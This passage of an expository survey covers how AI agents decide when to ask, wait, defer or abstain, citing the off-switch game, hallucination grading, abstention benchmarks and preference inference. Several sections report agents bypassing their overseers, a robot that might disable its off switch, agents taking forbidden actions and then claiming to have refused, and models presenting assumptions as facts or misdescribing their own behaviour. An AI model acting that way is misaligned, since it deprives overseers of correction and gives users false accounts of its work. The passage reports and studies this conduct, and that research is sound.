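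Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used a similar reward to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of a larger agent. If *G* is the user's true goal, written as *L* tokens, *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* is a question and *A* is the answer, the reward is:

R = (log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)) / *L*

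The reward is zero if the model does not ask. It can be negative if the exchange makes the true goal seem less likely, which discourages useless questions. During training, a simulated user answered the model's questions. Deng and colleagues instructed this simulated user to reveal information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could earn the reward with generic ones.

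Deng and colleagues trained the questioner only on shop tasks, then tested it with five agents on 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. Average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. With an untrained questioner more than four times the size, average success was 23.0%, with 2.6 questions per task. In a separate test, success rose as the agent could ask more questions, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

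When Qwen3-8B acted as the agent in these tasks, most of its failures would have happened however well it asked questions. Its average success rate was 15.4% with vague requests and no questions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and 18% when it received the user's full intent at the start.

The reward is also limited because it measures how much an answer reveals about the goal, not how much better the agent would do by knowing it. A question about a detail that hardly affects the result could receive the same reward as one about a detail that decides it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) addresses this for software tasks by studying which missing details affect success and which questions users can answer, and using both findings to set the training reward.

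*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real users. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for an image. During training, Qwen3-8B questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own version of the description. Its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

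When the models could ask one question for each missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people tried to reproduce photographs by describing them and answering questions. Each person used both the trained and the untrained model. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The conversation also increased the generated images' similarity to the photographs, on an automatic measure, by nearly twice as much as with the untrained model. However, the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote longer answers, so asking fewer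 questions did not reduce the amount of reading and writing.

The study shows that a model can learn what to ask, but provides less evidence about when it should ask. The model asked a question on every turn, up to 15, and the participants decided when to stop. In simulations where the model could decide when to stop, it usually asked too few questions, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because training had fixed the number of questions and rewarded the model only for using them well. Training with simulated users who could lose patience did not clearly help with impatient users.

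Benchmarks are beginning to test agents' decisions about whether to ask the user for help. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), HiL-Bench penalises agents both for asking too much and for not seeking help when they need it. Another benchmark, LHAW, has 285 underspecified versions of longer tasks, and models differ widely in how they seek clarification on them.

Participants in the image study could look at the photograph throughout, so there was always a correct answer to find. But an owner who has never thought about whether to patch or overhaul a machine may have no preference for the agent to discover. If asked anyway, the owner may choose one just to give an answer, as N might say 0.5 when pressed for a number. The agent should then explain what each option involves before asking, and treat the reply as weaker evidence of what the owner will want later.

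## Waiting and handing the decision over

An agent that cannot usefully search or ask may still be able to postpone the decision or leave it to someone else. Suppose the repair now requires cutting open a sealed casing, which is irreversible. The repair gains 100 if it works and loses 80 if it fails, and the agent thinks success and failure are equally likely. Leaving the machine alone is worth 0. The agent can also wait a week before deciding, which reduces its payoff by 5. Repairing the machine now has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = 10.

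In one version of the case, the machine is either a model on which the repair always works or one on which it never does, and the manufacturer will tell the agent which within the week. An agent that waits will open the casing only if the repair is going to work, so waiting is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 − 5 = 45. In another version, success depends on whether the metal cracks as it cools after the cut, which happens half the time and which nobody can predict. A week later the agent would face the same gamble, so waiting is worth 10 − 5 = 5. The probability of success is one half in both versions, but the agent should wait in the first and act now in the second.

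Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the result of one trial on a similar machine arrives during the week, and N, W and S have the Beta distributions used earlier.

| What the week brings | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's answer | 10 | 45 |
| Nothing | 10 | 5 |
| One trial, for N | 10 | 15 |
| One trial, for W | 10 | 6.4 |
| One trial, for S | 10 | 5 |

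Only N should wait. After a failed trial, both N and W would leave the machine alone, but the expected loss W would avoid is too small to make the week worth 5. W would break even with four trials and should wait if it expects at least five. S would open the casing whatever the trial showed.

### Quasi-option value

Economists worked out the value of waiting while studying land. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody could undo the development and the benefits of preserving the area were uncertain. Claude Henry published two papers on irreversible decisions in the same year. As Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?*, this work exposed a flaw in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which approves any project whose expected benefits exceed its costs. That rule ignores what the decision maker might learn by holding off. The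 missing amount is the *quasi-option value*:

QOV = (value of waiting if the agent will learn) − (value of waiting if it will not)

In the first version of the example this is 45 − 5 = 40, which is the value of information to an agent that has already decided to wait. The prospect of the manufacturer's answer improves the agent's position by only 35, from 10 to 45, because without that prospect the agent would have acted at once and avoided the cost of waiting.

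Traeger adds a second quantity, the *simple option value*, which is what the agent gains from being able to act later rather than only now or never, even if it learns nothing in the meantime. In this example it is 5. The agent should act now only if the expected net benefit of doing so is greater than the sum of the two option values. When the manufacturer's answer is on its way, the net benefit of 10 is less than 40 + 5, so the agent should wait. When the metal is cracking, the quasi-option value is 0 and 10 is more than 5, so it should act now.

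The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, lists three conditions for a quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. None of them requires the agent to dislike risk, and the agent in the example only maximises its expected gain.

An action can be partly reversible. Suppose the agent could reseal the casing when the manufacturer's answer arrived, for a total loss of *L* instead of 80. Acting now would then be worth 50 − *L*/2, which is more than 45 if *L* is below 10. An agent that can correct a mistake with so small a loss should act first and correct it if necessary.

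### When waiting is the riskier choice

The agent should act now if waiting a week for the manufacturer's answer costs more than 40. Waiting can also cause irreversible damage. Suppose a frost this week would burst the machine if it were still sealed, for a loss of 80, but opening the casing today would drain it and prevent this. If the probability of frost is *q*, waiting is worth 45 − 130*q*, which is less than 10 once *q* is above 0.27. The agent should then open the casing today, even though it could learn everything it needs to know by waiting.

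Leaving things as they are is therefore not always the cautious choice. Under Bewley's rule, an agent that treats a sealed casing as the status quo might leave it sealed until the frost came. Many environmental decisions carry irreversible losses from both acting and waiting. The OECD points out that policy costs can be as irreversible as lost benefits when the money goes into equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet.

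An agent with no evidence may also not know whether waiting will teach it anything. Traeger's model avoids this problem by assuming the decision maker learns the truth before the second period. Suppose instead that the agent assigns probability *r* to the manufacturer answering within the week. Waiting is then worth 45*r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 + 40*r*, so the agent should wait if *r* is above 1/8.

An agent that sets *r* at one half by default will wait. But if it has no evidence about *r* and uses a credal set containing every value from 0 to 1, the value of waiting ranges from 5 to 45. Maximin, which is usually considered cautious, then recommends opening the casing at once, the only option that can't be undone, because acting is worth 10 and the worst case for waiting is 5.

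The default can also go wrong if the agent keeps applying it. If no answer comes in the first week, an agent that still sets *r* at one half will wait again, and it could keep waiting indefinitely, losing 5 every week. An agent that treats *r* as an unknown rate and starts with Beta(1,1) will lower its estimate to 1/3 after one week without an answer and 1/4 after two. It will wait at most six weeks before acting. Better still, it could phone the manufacturer and ask whether anyone is working on an answer.

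### The off-switch game

Another way to benefit from what someone else knows is to let them decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this with a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. It wants to do what is best for her but is uncertain about *U*. It has three options:

- act immediately, bypassing the human, which is worth *U*;
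- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the human knows *U* and chooses well, she will allow the action whenever *U* is positive. Deferring to her is therefore worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0. Without her, the robot gets the average of *U* or 0, whichever is higher. The gain from deferring is:

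Δ = min( E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) )

The first term is the robot's gain over switching itself off, and the second is its gain over acting alone. If the owner of the sealed machine already knows which model it is, the terms are 50 and 40, so deferring to her gains 40. The gain is never negative, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem.

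Suppose the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The formula gives a gain of *s*/√(2π), or about 0.4*s*. If *s* is zero, the gain is zero, because the robot can learn nothing from the human's choice. The gain also shrinks as the robot becomes surer which option is better, falling to about 0.08*s* when the mean is one standard deviation above zero.

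Designers often replace an agent's uncertainty about its goal with the average of the possible goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this makes no difference if the agent can never learn more about the goal. But a person who can switch the agent off is a source of information about the goal, so discarding the uncertainty removes the agent's reason to leave the off switch alone.

The spread that matters here can be just as wide when the robot has a lot of evidence as when it has none. Suppose a repair agent has cleaned machines for a thousand owners, and the cleaning was worth 1 to half of them and −1 to the rest. Deferring to the next owner still gains 0.5, because she knows which group she belongs to. An agent with no records that thought both values equally likely would gain the same amount.

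### When the human or the agent is wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is likely to press it for no good reason.

The sealed casing example shows how these two factors interact. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever model she has. Deferring to her is worth 50 − 90*e*, so the agent should defer as long as she errs less than 44% of the time. If the agent becomes 95% sure that the repair will work, acting alone is worth 91 and deferring is worth 95 − 99*e*, so it should defer only if she errs less than about 4% of the time. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring, and does worse by deferring if the human ever makes a mistake.

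Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people mostly err when little is at stake. They find that a robot with a mean of exactly 0 should defer however unreliable the human is, provided she is still more likely to choose correctly than not. With any other mean, it should defer only if its uncertainty is large enough relative to her unreliability. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and similarly finds that, if the human is not fully rational, a robot that leaves its off switch working must be uncertain about what she wants.

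These results assume that the agent's confidence is justified. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the repair will work, but the true chance is 50%, and the owner errs 10% of the time. The agent will bypass her, which is worth 10 on average, although deferring would have been worth 41. A faulty model can therefore lead an agent to bypass its owner when it most needs her correction.

A designer might respond by making the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this gave the robot more reason to defer but made it less useful on average, especially when it had many actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what the human wants cannot work out which action to propose. If N knows nothing about what an owner wants done with her machine, it should ask her an open question instead of proposing a random repair.

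The off-switch game also leaves out other sources of information about the human's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with access to such sources might have reason to disable the switch first, then gather the information and decide for itself.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The simplest way for a language model to avoid deciding is to abstain, for example by answering "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests discourage this. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. They asked a large model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

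Part of their explanation concerns facts with little evidence behind them. In its first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This is because the share of facts that appear only once indicates how many others never appear, and the model can't infer a birthday from a pattern.

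Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet it scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

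Their remedy is to tell the model a threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that its answer is right, the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

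The argument shows which strategy earns the highest score, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. Still, developers who choose between models by their scores will tend to favour the ones that guess. The proposed rule also depends only on the probability of being right. If someone asked N, W and S whether the next repair will succeed, all three would answer at a threshold of 0.4 and abstain at 0.75. N would earn no extra points for adding that it could find out by running a trial, nor would S for explaining that more trials would hardly help.

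Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and correct answers. Disagreement is a reasonable sign that a model is inventing a birthday, but a poorer sign of missing evidence when the question concerns chance. An agent with S's hundred trials would also give varying answers if it had to say yes or no.

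### Tests of abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered directly. Some had no known answer, while others contained a false assumption or left out essential information. One question asked how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Models could pass by asking for more information or explaining what was missing.

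The models recognised famous unsolved questions fairly well, but were much less reliable when a question lacked a necessary detail. Increasing a Llama model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. In their reasoning, they often expressed doubt or made up the missing detail, then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. In Kirichenko and colleagues' study, a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

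The models in AbstentionBench are old, but newer ones show similar weaknesses. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that can plan for robots on 6,069 instructions paired with images. They abstained in 41.3% of cases where the object in the instruction was missing from the image, but in only 2.6% of cases where the instruction could refer to more than one object. Models in the GPT-5.4 family abstained less when they used more reasoning.

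*PhantomBench* (2026) comes closer to comparing no evidence with weak evidence. It tested models on concepts that do not exist and found that their behaviour reliably predicted how they handled rare real ones. This suggests that models rely on the same habits in both cases. However, the two behaviours could be correlated even if a model abstains more often on invented concepts than on rare ones.

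### Agents that act before they object

When an agent can use tools, abstaining late may be useless. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should complete the first task in each pair but not the second, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first task and either refuses the second or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses would pass none, and one that chooses at random could pass at most 25%.

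The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should not, and passed 45.7% of the pairs. If success on one task in a pair were unrelated to success on the other, the expected pass rate would be about 48%. Being able to do a task therefore did not help a model recognise when not to do it.

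Irreversibility also had little effect on the models' behavior. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only called for a report, and the judge classified almost the same share of responses as refusals for both. This is an imperfect test, because some of the changes could have been undone. In one task, a user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Checking the instructions first would have taken almost no time, and its quasi-option value lay in keeping the user's seat on the original flight until the contradiction was resolved.

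In 2.6% of the runs where they should have abstained, the agents took the forbidden action and then claimed to have refused. More often, they failed to use information they already had. When the problem emerged only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had shown it to the agent. On average, the agents passed 28% of pairs in the hardest category, conflicting evidence, and 67% in the easiest, missing tools. Each model attempted each task only once. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so later ones may do better.

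### Abstaining often and abstaining correctly

A model can abstain more often without weighing its chance of being right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave small open models factual questions with the confidence thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", this rose to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should not reduce abstention.

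The models might not have known how likely they were to be right. To check this, Moon gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to submit it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.037, so they largely ignored the threshold even when they were given the probability.

Larger models do better. Moon reports that the four models in Kalai and colleagues' study abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained.

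Moon also had a separate program decide whether to submit each answer. The program estimated the probability that the answer was correct by adjusting the model's own assessment to fit the model's past record, and submitted the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold could therefore never increase the number of answers submitted. When Moon fitted the adjustment to the test questions, the program clearly did better than the line offering "I abstain" at a threshold of 0.5. When he fitted it to one set of questions and used it on another, the program did worse than that line at a threshold of 0.75. For a new kind of question, there is no past record, so the program's designer must decide what it should assume.

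## Default preferences in place of unknown ones

Designers must also decide what an agent should assume about a user it knows nothing about. Suppose a user has not told a flight-booking agent whether she prefers an aisle or a window seat. The agent's record of her preferences could contain any of four entries.

| Entry | Meaning | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the aisle | She ranks the aisle above the window | Book the aisle |
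| Indifferent | She judges the two equally good | Book whichever is cheaper |
| Undecided | She has not judged which is better, or whether they are equal | Explain how they differ, or keep both available |
| Not known | The agent has no information about her view | Ask, if a mistake would matter enough |

The first three entries describe the user, while "not known" describes the agent. A null in a database could stand for any of the last three.

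### Indifferent or undecided

The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes indifference from indecision by why someone lacks a preference between options. Indifference comes from "a determination that they are equally preferable", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, whereas someone who is undecided has made no such determination.

A behaviourist would object that this makes no difference to what anyone does. The user has to sit somewhere, and an observer can assume she likes the seat she takes at least as much as the other. James Joyce replied that only some choices reveal what a person wants, and that we cannot tell which without knowing something about the person's state of mind.

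A tie and an undecided choice also respond differently to a small improvement. If the airline takes £5 off one of the seats, the discount breaks a tie but may not settle an undecided choice, as with the buyer's slightly higher offer under E-admissibility.

| User | Same price | Window £5 cheaper | Aisle £5 cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers the aisle | Aisle | Aisle | Aisle |
| Indifferent | Either | Window | Aisle |
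| Undecided | Either | Either | Either |

The agent would need to see several choices to tell these users apart, because an undecided user might happen to take the cheaper seat both times. The discount must also be large enough for the user to care about, but too small to outweigh any real preference she might have.

Philosophers use the same test to argue that some options are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career would not clearly beat the musical one. Ruth Chang named this the small improvement argument in 2002, although Leonard Savage had hinted at a version for preferences in 1954.

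The test shows that the person is not indifferent, but it doesn't show why. One career may actually be better, and the person may not know enough to tell. Or, as Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008), the pattern could come from vagueness in words like "better than". The explanation affects what an agent should do next. If the user is undecided because she has never flown overnight and doesn't know how often people will climb over her, the agent can tell her. If she knows all this and still cannot rank the seats, more information will not help, and the agent should book either one without asking again.

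### What a confident default hides

Suppose the user does prefer one of the two seats. The penalty is 10 for booking the wrong one and 1 for asking her. An agent with no evidence about which she prefers gives each seat a probability of 0.5. Guessing would then have an average penalty of 5, so the agent asks.

Suppose the designer has stored a default that assigns a 95% probability to the user wanting an aisle seat. The agent calculates that booking the aisle will lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, which is less than it would lose by asking, so it does not ask. If users are in fact evenly split, booking the aisle loses 5 on average, ten times what the agent calculated. But if 95% of users do want the aisle, the default is right, and asking everyone would lose 0.5 more per booking than not asking.

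A uniform default, like the one a variant of INFOGATHERER used when its documents gave no probability, at least leaves the agent with a reason to ask. In the seat example, any default above 90% removes that reason. If the agent is unsure where the 95% came from, it can assign a probability *d* that someone measured the figure and assume that users are otherwise evenly split. The expected loss from booking the aisle without asking is then 5 − 4.5*d*, which is less than 1 only if *d* is above 8/9. The agent should therefore skip the question only if it is at least 89% sure that the default is based on data.

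The harm a default does also depends on how the designer stores it. Suppose agent N has no records of earlier users, agent W has seen two out of four choose the aisle, and agent S has seen fifty out of a hundred. Without a default, all three have a credence of 0.5 and ask the user. If the designer enters the default as Beta(19,1), it counts as much as twenty observed users.

| Agent | Credence that the user wants the aisle | Expected loss from not asking | Asks? |
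|---|---|---|---|
| N | 19/20 = 0.950 | 0.50 | No |
| W | 21/24 = 0.875 | 1.25 | Yes |
| S | 69/120 = 0.575 | 4.25 | Yes |

Evidence can override a default stored this way, and four users are enough to make W ask. If the designer stores it as a fixed 0.95, none of the agents will ask, and S will ignore its hundred records.

N also may never find out that the default is wrong, because it never asks. It could ask its first ten users and keep the default only if at least eight want the aisle. If the default is right, it passes this check 99% of the time, and asking costs 5 more in total than booking the aisle for all ten. If users are evenly split, the default passes only about 5% of the time.

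### Recommending shows nobody has rated

Recommender systems fill in unknown preferences on a large scale. In 2008, Hu, Koren and Volinsky described one for television in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*. Viewers did not rate any shows, so the system inferred their tastes from what they watched.

For each viewer *u* and show *i*, the system counts how many times the viewer has watched the whole show, *r*. Watching 70% of it counts as 0.7. The system then stores two numbers. The preference *p* is 1 if the viewer has watched any of the show and 0 otherwise. The confidence *c* is:

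*c* = 1 + α*r*

Hu and colleagues found that α = 40 worked well. An unwatched show therefore has a preference of 0 with a confidence of 1, while a show watched once has a preference of 1 with a confidence of 41. The system looks for a list of numbers **x** for each viewer and **y** for each show that minimise:

Σ *c* (*p* − **x** · **y**)² + λ (Σ |**x**|² + Σ |**y**|²)

The first sum covers every viewer-show pair, and the second term penalizes extreme values. An error about a show someone watched once counts 41 times as much as an error about one they haven't watched. The system recommends the unwatched shows with the highest predicted preference, **x** · **y**.

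Hu and colleagues gave unwatched shows low confidence because a viewer who didn't watch a show may dislike it, but may also never have heard of it or have been busy when it was on. Watching isn't conclusive evidence either, since the viewer may have fallen asleep with the television on. Systems that use ratings usually leave out the missing ones, but omitting unwatched shows would leave only positive examples. Hu and colleagues report that separating preference from confidence was essential for improving the predictions.

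Low-confidence defaults can have a large effect when there are enough of them. If a viewer has watched 50 out of 10,000 shows once each, the watched shows have a total confidence of 2,050 and the unwatched ones 9,950, so about 83% of the total weight is on values that nobody observed. This does little harm as long as the system only ranks shows, because a good match will still score higher than a poor one. Interpreting the default zeros as dislikes would be a mistake.

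The system also represents no evidence and weak evidence of dislike in the same way. A show that came out yesterday and one that the viewer has scrolled past a hundred times both get a preference of 0 and a confidence of 1. A new viewer who has watched nothing has a preference of 0 for every show, so the formula is smallest when all the numbers in **x** are zero, and the predicted preference for every show is exactly 0. The system therefore represents a new viewer in the same way as one who is indifferent between all shows.

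### Filling in missing answers

Statisticians call filling in missing data *imputation*. Suppose an airline asks 100 travellers how much they would pay to choose their seat. Forty answer, with an average of £10 and a standard deviation of £4. The standard error of the average, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true average, is 4/√40, or about £0.63.

With *single imputation*, the airline fills each gap with one value, such as the average. It now seems to have 100 answers, sixty of them exactly £10. The standard deviation falls to £2.51 and the standard error to £0.25. The estimate looks two and a half times as precise as it is, because the calculation counts sixty guesses as observations.

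The statistician Donald Rubin proposed *multiple imputation* to correct this. The airline creates several complete datasets, filling the gaps in each with random values that the observed answers make plausible. It analyses each dataset separately and combines the results. With *m* datasets, the variance of the combined estimate is:

T = W + (1 + 1/*m*) B

In this example W, the average variance within the datasets, is 0.16, and B, the variance between their estimates, is about 0.24. As the number of datasets grows, T approaches 0.40, which gives a standard error of £0.63 again. The airline has learned nothing more about the sixty travellers, but its standard error no longer overstates the precision of its estimate.

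A booking agent could do something similar by sampling twenty sets of preferences from its beliefs about what the user might want, then planning for each. If half the plans have an aisle seat and half a window seat, the agent can tell that it is missing a preference that affects the booking. But if it samples from an unsupported 95% default, about nineteen of the twenty plans will have the same seat. Multiple imputation cannot correct an overconfident model, because it only preserves the uncertainty the model already has.

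### When silence is informative

Imputation based on the answers people gave also assumes that people who didn't answer are similar to those who did, at least after accounting for what is known about them. Statisticians call data *missing not at random* when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself.

Suppose an airline gives everyone a window seat unless they fill in a form. Of 1,000 travellers, half want an aisle seat and half want a window seat. The form is filled in by 80% of those who want an aisle seat, but only 10% of those who want a window seat do so, since they will get one anyway.

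| | Want the aisle | Want the window | Share wanting the aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in the form | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| Did not fill it in | 100 | 450 | 18% |

A designer who looked only at the forms would set a default of 89% for the aisle, but the default would apply only to people who had not filled in a form. With the earlier penalty of 10 per mistake, giving these people aisle seats would lose an average of 8.2 per person, which is worse than choosing at random. Giving them window seats would lose 1.8, and asking them would lose only 1.

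The agent can learn something from silence here because travellers know what will happen if they do nothing and can easily change it. If nobody could find the form, the agent would learn nothing from their silence. The airline can't tell from the completed forms which situation it is in, so it has to contact some of the people who didn't respond and find out what they wanted.

### Rewards that leave something out

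An agent's reward function usually adds up points for features of the outcome. Any feature the designer did not think of gets no points, so the agent treats the designer as indifferent to it.

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as a complete description. In their main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target, then uses the robot somewhere that also has lava. They assume that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the original setting:

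P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces there)

The constant β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The original setting had no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way there whatever the designer thought of lava. The written reward is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about lava's value as it was at the start, rather than wrongly assuming that the designer is indifferent to it.

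Suppose a shortcut across the lava saves 2 units of utility, and the robot thinks that touching lava could be worth anything from −10 to 10, with every value equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected utility would still take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for bad cases, which keeps it off the lava. But such a robot would also avoid harmless or useful things that its designer forgot to mention.

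If the robot can ask, it doesn't need this extra caution. After learning the value of lava, it would take the shortcut only if that value was above −2. This raises its expected gain from 2 to 3.6, so asking is worth 1.6. A robot that had stored the value of lava as 0 would expect to gain nothing by asking. As in the off-switch game, replacing an uncertain value with its average removes the reason to consult a person.

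*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes another source of evidence about preferences, the present state of the environment. Suppose someone tells a robot to go to a door, and there is a vase in its path. Nobody has mentioned the vase, but people have been walking around the room and it is still intact. If they didn't care about it, somebody would probably have broken it by now. The robot considers what people with different preferences would have done in the past, and gives more weight to the preferences that make the present state likely.

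Suppose, for illustration, that residents who don't care about the vase have a 10% chance of breaking it each day, and residents who do care have a 0.1% chance. After thirty days, the chance that the vase is intact is about 4% if they don't care and 97% if they do. A robot that started with a credence of 0.5 that they care should raise it to about 0.96 when it finds the vase intact. If the residents had moved in that morning, the intact vase would be almost no evidence that they care.

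Inferring preferences from the state of people's surroundings depends on knowing what they could have done and how long they have had to do it. People also leave things alone because they are busy or have no money, and a robot that overlooked this would wrongly infer from peeling paint in a hallway that the owner likes it.

### Assumptions that users never see

Language-model agents also fill in missing preferences, and they don't always tell the user. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, studied how 18 models carried out 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. Each model attempted every task three times. It could search the web, run code and question a simulated user who had additional details. The researchers then classified how each agent responded to the first missing fact that could change the result:

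- it asked and waited for a reply;
- it gave an answer and asked at the same time;
- it went ahead and identified its assumptions;
- it went ahead and treated its assumptions as facts;
- it left out the affected part without explanation.

Most GPT and Claude models tended to identify their assumptions, except some smaller ones. Qwen and Google's models more often treated their assumptions as facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a traveller who depends on public transport and books accommodation based on an agent's plan, then discovers that the plan assumed she had a car.

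They also asked 14 of the models how they usually behave, putting each question to them ten times.

| Behaviour | Share of self-reports | Share of observed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead and identifies its assumptions | 62.1% | 35.5% |
| Asks the user both before and after its first answer | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Explains conflicting requirements and offers an alternative | 100% | 42.8% |

These gaps arise partly because the researchers asked about typical behaviour. A model that stated its assumptions in 40% of cases could correctly choose that answer every time if it did nothing else more often. A fairer comparison is whether a model's most common answer matched its most common behaviour. Across all 23 kinds of behaviour in the study, the two matched 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random answers. Asking a model whether it states its assumptions is therefore a poor substitute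 for checking its behaviour.

The classifications, made by the language model Qwen3.8-27B, are imperfect. The model agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 84% of the cases where there was a majority. All three annotators agreed in only 47% of cases.

This behaviour may be hard to change by imitation. When Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on transcripts from Claude Opus 5, its handling of missing information became less like Claude's, though the change was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They also tested whether instructions could change how models handle missing information, but the instruction was to leave out the affected part, so the experiment doesn't show how well models would follow an instruction to state their assumptions.

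### Preferences that users have not formed

Asking users what they want assumes that they know, but Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that users often don't. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may not know that tread depth affects where she can walk safely, so she cannot say what depth she wants.

A distinction borrowed from economics separates product features into three kinds. People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For an *experience* feature, they need to see examples first. For a *credence* feature, such as fabric when the options are two unfamiliar ones, they first need an explanation.

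To test this, the researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. After seeing examples, they stated a preference 85% of the time, and after reading an explanation, 75% of the time. The same feature could be easy for one person and difficult for another, so a designer cannot simply list which questions users can answer.

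The study counted any written preference as a success. Some participants may have written something because the form asked them to, so the percentages are probably upper limits on how many preferences they really formed.

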